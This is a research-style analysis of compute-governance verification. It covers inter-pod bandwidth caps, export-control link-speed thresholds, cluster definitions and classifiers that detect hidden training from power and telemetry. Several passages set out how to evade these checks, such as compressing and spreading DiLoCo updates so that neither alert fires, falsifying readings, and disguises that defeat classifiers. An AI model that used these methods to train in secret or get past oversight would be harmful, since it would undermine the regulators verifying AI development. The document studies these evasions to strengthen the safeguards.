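The monitoring program took readings from the network card and PCIe every 15 seconds. The chips can finish a gradient exchange in milliseconds, so readings this far apart can't show individual exchanges. Sarbakysh and Moskvin plotted five-minute averages, each based on about 20 readings. Ordinary training looks like a steady flow in their graphs, but they say the real traffic was a series of bursts close to the link's full speed.

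### Workloads and results

For the forbidden activity, the researchers trained two models across all four chips. These were Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters, and Mixtral 3.7B, a small mixture-of-experts model. Both jobs continued training existing models. The software used full sharding, which divides the parameters among all the chips instead of giving each node a complete copy. The chips must therefore collect parameters from one another in every forward pass and combine gradients in every backward pass, so more data crosses between nodes than if they exchanged only gradients. Traffic averaged 2 to 3 GB/s.

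The prototype served three models as the permitted activity. Llama 2 70B answered text prompts. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 140 GB and just fits in one node's 160 GB of memory, so little besides prompts and answers had to cross the link, and traffic was around 10 KB/s. Stable Diffusion XL generated images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from short captions, with traffic peaking at about 700 KB/s. Wan2.2 generated five-second videos, which caused less traffic than the images because each video needs much more computation, so the bursts of traffic came further apart.

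Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo. Each node trained its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and the nodes averaged their changes every 500 steps. The total data sent between nodes fell from over 10 TB with ordinary training to about 100 GB. The link was idle most of the time, with occasional bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s.

| Workload | Traffic between nodes | Above 1 MB/s? |
|---|---|---|
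| Ordinary training, both models | 2–3 GB/s | Yes |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 500 steps | Bursts of 150–200 MB/s | Yes |
| Loading a model | Brief spike | Yes |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 KB/s | No |
| Video generation | Less than images | No |
| Text generation | About 10 KB/s | No |

They put training traffic at about 100,000 times that of text inference, based on a graph in which training averaged 1 GB/s. At 2 to 3 GB/s, the ratio would be 200,000 to 300,000. They also describe image generation as roughly an order of magnitude below training. This understates their result, since the image peaks were nearly 3,000 times lower than ordinary training and more than 200 times lower than the DiLoCo bursts.

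Using DiLoCo to exchange updates every 500 steps instead of every step should have cut the traffic at least 500-fold, but the total fell only about 100-fold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not explain the difference. The runs may have differed in length, or the updates may have used more bits per number than the ordinary traffic. In either case, a developer seriously trying to hide a training run would probably send less data than these runs did.

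### The two alert rules

One alert fires when a reading of traffic between nodes exceeds 1 MB/s, and the other fires when the total exceeds 2 GB in an hour. The hourly rule is stricter for steady traffic, since 2 GB an hour averages 0.56 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also consider it more reliable, because momentary rates are noisy.

Both kinds of training triggered the 1 MB/s alert. None of the inference workloads did, apart from the expected burst while a model loaded.

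The hourly rule is mainly meant to stop a developer from sending data between readings. This link can carry 2 GB in a sixth of a second and almost 190 GB in 15 seconds. Ordinary training at 2 GB/s would use up the 2 GB hourly allowance in one second. A single uncompressed DiLoCo update for Llama 3.1 8B, at 16 bits per parameter, is 16 GB, eight times the allowance.

But the hourly rule could also flag an honest operator. An hour of image generation at 700 KB/s would send 2.5 GB and trigger the alert. The traffic in the test came in bursts, so the hourly total was probably lower. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report no such alarm. Still, the margin is small for a server that received one image request every two seconds.

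### What a busy server would send

That request rate is the main weakness of the comparison, because it left the inference servers mostly idle while the training runs kept the chips busy.

The text test also used one request every two seconds, with answers of about 500 words, or around 330 tokens per second. In April 2025 results for MLPerf, a standard industry benchmark, NVIDIA reported 98,443 tokens per second for the same model, Llama 2 70B, on a server with eight B200s. That is about 300 times the test's rate. If the measured 10 KB/s grew in proportion, such a server would send 3 MB/s, three times the proposed cap. Most of this would be formatting and other overhead, because the tokens themselves need only about 200 KB/s at two bytes each. A busy text service could therefore stay under the 1 MB/s cap, but only if the operator removed the overhead before the data crossed the link.

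Images are harder to keep under the cap. A peak of 700 KB/s at one image every two seconds implies about 1.4 MB per image, which is plausible for an image of those dimensions saved without loss of quality. As of September 2025, NVIDIA listed a record of 3.59 images per second per chip with the same model, Stable Diffusion XL. At that rate, one chip would send about 5 MB/s, and a server with eight chips would send about 40 MB/s, or 40 times the cap.

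The estimate depends on file size, which a service could reduce by compressing its images. At 200 KB per image, the eight-chip server would still send almost 6 MB/s. To stay under 1 MB/s, it would have to shrink each image to about 35 KB, which would visibly damage most pictures of this size.

At 1.4 MB per image, the busy server would send about 145 GB in an hour, more than the DiLoCo run sent in total. The server's chips are much newer than the prototype's A100s, so the two aren't directly comparable. But it means a verifier can't raise the cap to suit image services and still assume that anything below it is harmless. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their tests "alleviate" the concern that image or video generation might exceed the limits, which is true for a lightly used service but probably not for a busy one.

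Separate bandwidth caps for each direction of traffic would be a partial solution. An image server sends out megabytes but receives only short captions, perhaps a few kilobytes per second for the eight-chip server. A regulator could therefore let image services send a lot but receive very little, which would still obstruct joint training. This would not work for services that edit pictures, since their users upload images too.

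Video appears to need less bandwidth than images. MLCommons (2026), the organisation behind MLPerf, chose the same model as Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Wan2.2, for its video benchmark, and drew prompts from the same collection. NVIDIA lists a rate of 0.655 videos per second for a rack of 72 GB300s. If each video were 2 MB, the rack would send 1.3 MB/s, while the same number of chips generating images at the record rate would send about 360 MB/s. Longer or sharper videos would make larger files but would also take longer to generate, so the finding that video needs less bandwidth than images should hold at full load.

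### A weak attempt at evasion

A hard cap of 1 MB/s would stop ordinary training, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin claim. Sending 10 TB at that rate takes about 116 days, while the run originally sent that much in about an hour.

The DiLoCo run sent about 100 GB, which takes 28 hours at 1 MB/s. That is perhaps 20 to 30 times as long as the ordinary run took, well short of the hundredfold slowdown that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* set as a goal. A developer might reasonably accept a one-day delay.

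DiLoCo was also easy to detect because the nodes sent their updates uncompressed and all at once. With the compression settings of Covenant-72B, the largest model trained over the internet, an update for Llama 3.1 8B would shrink to about 220 MB. If the two nodes exchanged updates every ten minutes and spread each transfer evenly over that time, each would send 0.37 MB/s, or 1.3 GB an hour, which would trigger neither alert.

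Two such nodes are too few to pose a threat. At 40% of peak speed, nearly 1,300 of them would have to run for a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The data each node downloads would also grow with the number of participants, as it did for Covenant-72B. With 20 nodes, each would download more than 4 GB per round, which would take over an hour at 1 MB/s.

The experiment shows that a simple alert detects basic DiLoCo. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that their attempt was naive and that they don't know whether a dangerous training run could work with much less traffic.

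### What four chips leave untested

Every model the team served could run inside one node. Larger models, such as those DeepSeek serves from groups of 144 chips, need larger pods, and the prototype did not measure how much traffic would leave those pods under realistic conditions.

The test also excluded common ways to speed up inference, such as storing the intermediate results from a prompt so that the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. Some companies move these stored results between servers, which can take far more bandwidth than sending the text itself. The test included no non-AI jobs, such as weather simulation, and no research experiments, although Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that AI companies use a significant share of their chips for such experiments.

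The monitor covered only the main Ethernet card and PCIe, the two routes that the test workloads used. A complete monitor would also have to cover any other network cards and the separate network that administrators use to manage the servers. The operator could easily falsify the readings, so the results show only what traffic looks like when no one tampers with them.

The researchers describe themselves as "fairly confident in the conclusions but less confident about individual details". They are most confident that the basic mechanism is easy to set up and withstands simple attempts to get around it. They leave open whether a bandwidth limit would also restrict reinforcement learning, or training that updates only a small fraction of a model's parameters. They would also like a way to calculate the right limit without first running every kind of workload for a long time.

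The researchers' first priority for further work is to repeat the tests on newer chips with faster links, where they expect similar results. Their second is to try to break the system, and their third is to look for the worst realistic cases. The image estimate suggests running the same models at full load first. That test would need no new hardware and could show within days whether 1 MB/s is workable.

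### Since July

Nobody appears to have published a replication by early October 2026. The closest thing is *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from Lucid Computing, which plans to build a similar system. The design would cap a rack of 72 chips at 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, which is 125 times the prototype's limit for a node and about 3.5 times as much per chip.

The company arrived at this figure by estimating what a fully loaded rack would need. Incoming text could reach 1.8 MB/s, or 5 to 6 MB/s with encryption and formatting. Prompts containing many images could require 30 to 60 MB/s, and the company doubled the upper figure to leave room. These estimates come from an appendix that an AI research tool produced, and nobody has checked them on real hardware. If they are right, 1 MB/s is too low for a busy rack, even one that handles only text. The appendix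 doesn't cover image generation, which could exceed the 125 MB/s cap if the images were lightly compressed.

Because the cap is so loose, Lucid Computing aims only to prevent the training of models much larger than those a rack is built to serve. In its example, the rack serves a model with 6 trillion parameters and a cheating developer wants to train one with 60 trillion. A training copy of the larger model would need the memory of 36 to 71 racks, so the developer couldn't use DiLoCo, which requires a whole copy in each rack. The racks would have to pass activations to one another over the slow links. The design makes this harder by sending every request to a randomly chosen rack, so a rack can't reliably reach the one holding the next layers.

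The company estimates that training would take at least 350 times as much computing time under these conditions. Much of this slowdown depends on the random routing. According to the appendix, it could be as low as 25-fold if an operator could choose which racks shared a router. The company is working on a version for outsiders to attack.

The design is not meant to stop training that fits inside one rack. It would also do little to stop the DiLoCo run in the July test, because at 125 MB/s the nodes could exchange an uncompressed 16 GB update in about two minutes.

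## Link speed as a legal threshold

No government has yet capped the traffic between pods, but for about a year US export law used link speed to help decide which AI chips a company could sell to China without a licence. Regulators and treaty drafters have also used link speed to define a computing cluster. In both cases, the targets of the rule could avoid it by choosing slower links. The export case is better documented because a Chinese developer trained a leading model on chips with slower links and published how.

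### The 600 GB/s rule

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, citing their use in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if it met two conditions.

The first condition was a processing score of at least 4,800. The exporter calculated this score by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it worked on. A chip could reach the threshold with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. The other condition was a transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s to and from other chips, counting both directions and all the chip's connections except those to its working memory.

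Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 GB/s. Both thresholds were at or just below the specifications of this chip, which was already on sale. This suggests that the department based the thresholds on existing products and did not work out how fast links have to be for training. The H100 was well above both thresholds, with a score of about 15,800 and links of 900 GB/s.

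The link condition kept the rule narrow. Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, stressed at a public briefing that the restrictions applied only to chips with very high performance that could also send information to other chips very rapidly (Kendler, 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). She said the department wanted to affect commercial activity as little as possible. A powerful gaming card could exceed 4,800 and still be exempt because it had no fast links to other cards.

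But because the rule required both conditions, a manufacturer could escape it by changing only one. The same document contained a much lower tier that covered any chip with either 8 trillion operations per second or a transfer rate of 150 GB/s. This tier covered far more chips, but it required licences mainly for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea, so its breadth did little harm to trade.

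### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia had a substitute, the A800, on the Chinese market within about a month. Euronews (2022) reported in early November that a Chinese distributor was listing the chip with a transfer rate of 400 GB/s. At least two large server makers were offering it, one in a product it had previously advertised with the A100. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban on Chip Exports*, the other main specifications were identical or nearly identical to the A100's.

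Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second point mattered because the rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the restricted speed. If buyers could have restored the faster links with new software, the A800 would have needed a licence.

Nvidia did the same with the H100. The version for China, the H800, had links of 400 GB/s instead of 900 GB/s but was just as fast at the kinds of arithmetic used in AI. Fortune (2023) described the two products as tweaked and relabelled chips, made when the controls threatened to cost Nvidia hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. This was legal. Nvidia designed the chips to meet a published threshold by reducing link speed, the feature its customers would miss least.

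### Why the department dropped link speed

The department revised the rule in October 2023 and removed "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), attributed the change to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of how the earlier rule had affected national security.

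The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), gives a more specific reason for the revision as a whole. The bureau had learned that certain chips outside the 2022 rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It did not publish measurements or name the chips, but the description fits the A800 and H800. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the Commerce Department had removed the parameter that Nvidia designed its products for China around.

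(In one reply to a commenter, the bureau wrote that it was keeping the transfer-rate parameter. The revised thresholds don't contain it, so the reply appears to be a mistake.)

The revised rule kept the threshold of 4,800 but renamed the score "total processing performance". Removing the link condition was enough to cover both the A800 and the H800, since their scores were as high as those of the chips they replaced.

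The bureau also added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a score of only 1,600 now needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92. Without this rule, a manufacturer could replace one chip scoring 4,800 with three small, efficient ones scoring 1,600 each. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the aim was to prevent workarounds that "take certain chips and string them together". So by 2023 the department no longer relied on slow links to stop buyers from combining many weaker chips.

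Link speed had separated data-centre chips from gaming cards, so the bureau needed a new test when it dropped the limit. The rule now considers whether the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip for data centres. Gaming cards scoring below 4,800 are exempt, and those above it face lighter controls. Nvidia's RTX 4090 needed only an expedited review before export to China. CSET notes that a socket for high-bandwidth connections can count as evidence that a chip is meant for data centres. Fast links therefore still matter under the rule, but they are one factor among several and have no numerical limit.

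The table applies both rules to Nvidia's chips. It includes the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the revision.

| Chip | Performance score | Link speed, both directions | Licence for China under 2022 rule? | Under 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
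| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

### DeepSeek-V3 as a test

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of DeepSeek-R1, on H800s. According to the company's December 2024 technical report, pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the rule of six gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than three times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty draft and a third of the European threshold.

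These figures imply about 340 trillion useful operations per second on each chip, compared with the 400 trillion that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s. The two runs differed in more than link speed, so the links can't be assumed to explain the whole gap. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process up to twice as fast, so its chips fell further short of their potential than the two figures suggest. But V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, which needs more communication than Llama does. Isolating the effect of the slower links would require running the same model on both chips, and nobody has published such a comparison.

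*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a 2025 paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that the cut in link speed from 900 to 400 GB/s made tensor parallelism inefficient, so they avoided it in training. Instead, they divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight nodes.

This arrangement sends so much data between nodes that, without further measures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek therefore wrote a schedule that moves the data for one portion of text while the chips work on another. It also restricted each token to experts on at most four nodes. Each token's data crosses the slower network once per node, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips within that node.

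Managing these transfers took up 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, or 15%, and those units could not do arithmetic for the model meanwhile. At most, only part of this overhead comes from the export rule, because the rule had not led Nvidia to slow the network between nodes, where DeepSeek had the usual 400 Gbit/s card for every chip. A developer with H100s would have faced the same bottleneck there and might well have written similar software.

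The traffic of Llama 3.1 405B gives another rough estimate of how much the slower links would slow training. Its tensor parallelism needs about 19 GB/s per chip in each direction. An H100's links, at 450 GB/s each way, would be busy with this traffic about 4% of the time, while an H800's, at 200 GB/s, would be busy nearly 10% of the time. Even if none of the communication overlapped with the arithmetic, each training step would take only about 5% longer on H800s. The 19 GB/s is probably an underestimate, but doubling it would raise the slowdown to only about 11%, which a buyer could offset by adding a similar percentage of chips.

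DeepSeek also spent engineering time, which is harder to quantify. A less skilled team might have lost much more performance on the same hardware. But a company has to do this work only once, and DeepSeek later published its scheduling and communication software, so other developers with slow links could build on it.

### A slower chip and a capped pod

The 2022 rule and the proposed bandwidth caps restrict different links by very different amounts, so the H800 is weaker evidence against the caps than critics might suggest.

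The H800's links carry 400 GB/s per chip, or 200 GB/s in each direction. Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 Mbit/s for a 128-chip pod allows about 1 KB/s per chip, so the H800's links are around 200 million times faster. Nvidia cut the original speed by a little over half, while an inter-pod limit would cut it by many orders of magnitude.

Nvidia also met the export rule by slowing NVLink inside the server, without slowing the network between servers. An inter-pod limit would instead slow the links between pods and leave those inside each pod fast.

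DeepSeek spread one full set of its model's parameters over 1,024 chips, which would fill eight pods of 128. Each pod would hold two pipeline stages and pass on the intermediate results for about 1.6 million tokens per second. At 7,168 numbers per token and two bytes per number, this would require about 23 GB/s in each direction, or 180,000 times the proposed cap. DeepSeek was able to adapt to the H800 by rearranging its software, but under an inter-pod limit it would have needed a different training method, such as DiLoCo.

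The H800 is good evidence that slightly slower links between chips don't prevent large-scale training, but it is little evidence about whether a cap a thousand times slower than an office connection would. It is more useful as an example of how companies respond to a limit. Nvidia took weeks to design a product that fit just under the published number, and the department took a year to change that number. A regulator that published a cap for pods should expect developers to optimise for it in the same way.

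### Link speed returns to export policy

Once the rule no longer limited link speed, Nvidia restored it in the H20, which has the same 900 GB/s links as the H100 but only about 15% of its arithmetic speed. The H20's score of roughly 2,370 was just below 2,400, the lowest score at which the revised rule's lighter controls could apply to a chip of its density. The H20 also has faster memory than the original H100. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, often determines how quickly a model can generate answers, so the H20 was much better suited to inference than one would expect from its score.

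In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it up to about $5.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

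The 2025 requirement restored link speed as a legal criterion, but in a different form. In 2022, the controls covered a chip with fast links only if it also had a high arithmetic score, so a manufacturer could avoid them by slowing the links. Under the 2025 requirement, fast links alone could be enough to trigger the restriction, and a manufacturer would have to reduce both memory and link bandwidth to avoid it. The government imposed the requirement by notifying the company and did not at that point add a general link-speed threshold to the published regulations.

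The next major change also left out link speed. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its policy on Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. It agreed to consider licences for China case by case if a chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is under both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800 GB/s. Neither limit covers link speed, and the H200's links run at the same 900 GB/s as the H100's. The bureau can still attach other conditions to these licences, but a buyer who obtains one gets a chip without the H800's reduced link speed.

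### Deciding which machines form a cluster

Link speed is also useful in rules that require owners to report or register large clusters. A regulator needs some way to decide which machines count as one cluster, since a company might own many servers that have never worked on the same job.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report the location and total computing power of their largest clusters. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the order covered any set of machines in a single data centre that were "transitively connected" by networking of more than 100 Gbit/s and had a combined theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Two machines are transitively connected if a chain of fast links joins them through other machines. About 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic would reach the computing threshold,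 or half as many doing 8-bit arithmetic.

In September 2024, the department proposed a permanent reporting rule that would have raised the networking threshold to 300 Gbit/s and kept the computing threshold at 10^20 operations per second. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Raising the threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s narrowed the definition. A cluster with 200 Gbit/s links would have met the order's networking test but could have fallen outside the proposed rule. Links of that speed are fast enough for training, since they carry 25 GB/s and the full gradient exchange for Llama 3.1 405B averages only about 1 GB/s per chip. A server can have eight network cards, so whether the rule covered a cluster might depend on whether the regulator measured each link separately or added them together.

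The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty draft, published in November 2025, is far stricter. It would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and it sets its networking figure at 25 Gbit/s of total bandwidth between servers. It also treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place or if their owner has networked them to work together, so slower links don't exempt chips in the same building or distant chips that share a job. With distant chips, however, the verifier first has to discover that they are sharing a job.

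| Text | Networking figure | Computing threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Over 100 Gbit/s | 10^20 operations per second | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Proposed reporting rule, 2024 | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 10^20 operations per second | Not finalised before the order was revoked |
| Treaty draft, 2025 | Over 25 Gbit/s in total, or another link between the chips | More than 16 H100s | Proposal |

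Robi Rahman, a researcher at the same institute, tested definitions of this kind with a computer model of distributed training. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that they can miss a training run spread over many small sites, and estimates that such a run would cost about three times as much as a centralised one over ordinary broadband and far more over much slower connections. (He gives 300 Gbit/s as the networking figure for both the executive order and the proposed rule, but the order's own figure was 100.)

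The estimate depends on the accuracy of Rahman's model. He fitted its main efficiency factors to experiments that trained at most 16 copies of an AI model, with at most 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. He expects the general finding to hold, but says the precise values become very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. He also assumes that the developer has enough good training text and that all sites finish each round on time.

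Rahman's main amendment to the treaty draft would add a memory limit, so that a cluster would need registration if it exceeded 16 H100s in either computing power or accelerator memory (1,280 GB). Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a group of them can hold a large model and still fall below a limit on computing power alone. He estimates that the change would raise the cost of secretly training a model with 10^25 FLOP by about half and force the developer to run roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

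He expects little burden on ordinary users, since a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory. That margin shrinks with newer chips. Nvidia's GH200 has up to 144 GB, so nine of them would exceed the memory threshold, while it takes 17 to exceed the existing limit on computing power. The memory threshold would need regular review, as the export thresholds have.

Alongside the definition, Rahman recommends a registry of chips that can verify their location, rewards for whistleblowers, and inspections at short notice. Under their last arms treaty, the United States and Russia could each make 18 such inspections a year of the other's nuclear facilities. A training run spread across many sites needs many people to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them could report it.

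Rahman advises against capping the bandwidth of internet connections, which he rates as an extreme burden on the public and of little use against a state. Such caps would have to slow down millions of households to reach a few hidden sites, whereas an inter-pod limit applies to data centres that the regulator already knows about. He is more favourable to the fixed set, which he says would directly block the communication that distributed training depends on, though he too objects that it would miss many chips already in use.

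## Power, utilisation and memory as alternative signals

A verifier could measure other signals besides network traffic. Nvidia's accelerators have built-in sensors for power draw, activity and memory use, and several research groups have tried to recognise training from such readings without restricting the network.

### What training looks like from outside

Power draw has the clearest pattern. In each training step, the chips run close to full power while they calculate, then draw less while they exchange gradients. Every chip must wait for the slowest one, so power rises and falls across the whole cluster together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle that repeats about once a second. In its model, adapted from research on power grids, power in the low phase is about 30% below the peak. When a cluster serves customers, requests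 constantly start and finish, so its power draw fluctuates without a regular rhythm.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that training on a single chip stands out most at the end of a step, when the chip updates the model's parameters. This stage, which inference lacks, consists mostly of moving data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less current.

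Utilisation, the share of time a chip is busy, tends to stay high and steady during training because the text is ready in advance. During inference it depends on customer demand, but a popular service can also keep its chips fully busy. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100. In 101 of them, the balance between arithmetic and memory access was within the range typical of training. Reading prompts was especially similar to training on this measure.

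Training needs about eight times as much memory per parameter as inference, because the chips must store gradients and the optimiser state (running averages that determine the size of each parameter update). An 80 GB chip could therefore hold about 5 billion parameters for training or 40 billion for inference, not counting working memory. But full memory is weak evidence of training, since inference software often uses spare memory to store intermediate results. Tracking how quickly memory use rises when a job starts, and when it levels off, is more informative.

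Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy will be the hardest signal to hide, because training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. But a fully loaded chip might draw similar power in both cases and process a third as many tokens in training, so a verifier would also need to know how many tokens were processed.

### A classifier using nine readings

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia's management software provides on all its recent chips. They cover power, temperature, utilisation, memory, clock speeds and traffic over PCIe. The researchers sampled them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that the researchers had disguised, and 352 were inference. The other 185 included cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and scientific simulation.

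The researchers divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as average power and how regularly it fluctuated. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, labelled each window as training or not. It was 98.2% accurate on runs held back for testing. It missed 1.1% of the windows that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others.

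The classifier was also at least 99% accurate when the researchers fitted it to eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, so a regulator might not need examples from every type of chip. Its accuracy averaged 95.2% against disguises that were not in the data used to fit it, but fell to between 43% and 87% against an operator who knew how it worked.

The largest tests used eight chips in one server, while a frontier run uses thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to be easier to recognise because the chips have to communicate. In their tests, they detected at least 99.6% of the multi-chip training they had disguised.

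All of this assumes the readings are genuine, but they pass through software that the operator controls, as the network counters in the July prototype did. Rahman and Tajdari say a real system would need a tamper-resistant way to read the sensors, signed messages to the verifier and proof that nobody had altered the monitoring software.

### Meters that belong to the verifier

Gargiulo and Kulp measured power without relying on the operator's software by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. They also tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The method needs physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. Their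 inference recordings covered only prompt processing, so the 97% doesn't measure how well the classifier would recognise inference while a model is generating answers.

A verifier could also check whether a GPU's supply current matches the work the operator has declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) fitted a model only to recordings of permitted work, again on one H200. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows containing prohibited training. In a day of continuous monitoring, it found all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds.

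The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only 29 minutes of that time. With so little data on active serving, the true rate could be as high as six false alarms an hour. An alarm also indicates only that the work was undeclared, since the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI.

The verifier would have to supervise the reference recordings closely, because a contaminated reference can cause the monitor to miss training. The recordings would also have to cover more than one session, because a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Kimpson used one model with 168 million parameters, and a data centre serving many models would need a much larger library of recordings.

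Installing a probe on every chip would take a lot of work, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied a single meter on a data centre's power supply. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Two readings a second were enough. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small training experiments, that disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same model quality.

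The method is still untested on a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar cycle can trigger it. It searches only for cycles lasting between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. Each training step of Llama 3.1 405B took about 6.2 seconds by the earlier estimate, so its main cycle would be outside that range. A verifier could widen the search, but would then have to measure the false-alarm rate again.

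### Timing a chip's answers

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, studied what a verifier could learn without trusting the chip or its host computer. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle and measures how long the answer takes, which is longer when the chip is busy with other work. On an Nvidia T4, a small older chip, running a language model with seven billion parameters alongside the puzzle delayed the answers more than running one with about one billion.

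They also designed a memory test in which the verifier stores a block of random data in the chip's memory and later, at an unpredictable moment, requests a calculation that needs the block. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to free up space, fetching it over PCIe takes noticeably longer.

These tests show how busy a chip is and whether its memory is occupied, which is not enough to tell training from inference. A verifier might be able to fill enough memory to leave room for inference but not training, though this would also take away the working space that makes inference efficient. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators rather than proof. The puzzles also use electricity and computing time.

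### Cloud records and split training runs

Cloud providers already hold some of the relevant data. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024), cited in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), providers know what hardware each customer has reserved and for how long. To maintain their equipment, they also track traffic between nodes, data entering and leaving, and energy use. Some record how busy each chip is. Providers do not normally collect customers' code, data or training settings.

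Seferis and Fist want to use these records to catch developers who split a large training run into smaller jobs, perhaps with different providers, to stay below a reporting threshold. Their method compares each job with three thresholds, for total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between nodes. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest examining jobs of 10^24 or more.

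The method then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. It combines jobs that run one after another, and jobs that run at the same time if they exchange more than a certain amount of data. Providers would verify customers' identities and share records with one another or a regulator, using anonymous identifiers.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job can only add computation or traffic, so it can't bring the job below a threshold, but they do not test this on real records. This may be true of a given job, but a developer can also choose a training method that sends less data.

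Seferis and Fist suggest setting the data threshold a few orders of magnitude below the size of the model multiplied by the number of updates. For Llama 3.1 405B, that product is about 750 petabytes. A threshold a thousand times lower would be 750 terabytes, but with the communication settings of Covenant-72B, each copy of the model would send only about 340 terabytes. To catch such a run with a comfortable margin, the threshold would have to be about 75 terabytes, roughly ten thousand times lower than the product. Seferis and Fist doubted that low-communication training would work at scale, but they considered evidence only from models of up to about a billion parameters.

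The first step would also flag a lot of ordinary work. At their theoretical peak speed, 5,000 H100s pass 10^24 operations in less than three days, so most large inference services would count as potential training. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections because few companies can afford frontier training. But their proposal relies on cloud providers, and some of the largest developers, including Google and Meta, run their own data centres.

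### False alarms when prohibited training is rare

A classifier that is 98% accurate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are prohibited training runs and the rest involve no training. If the classifier gives each job one verdict, with the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, it would usually catch all 10 prohibited runs and occasionally miss one. It would also wrongly flag 3.06% of the other 9,990 jobs, or about 306, so only about one alarm in 32 would be correct.

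The result depends heavily on how common prohibited training is.

| Prohibited runs among 10,000 jobs | Runs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 306 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
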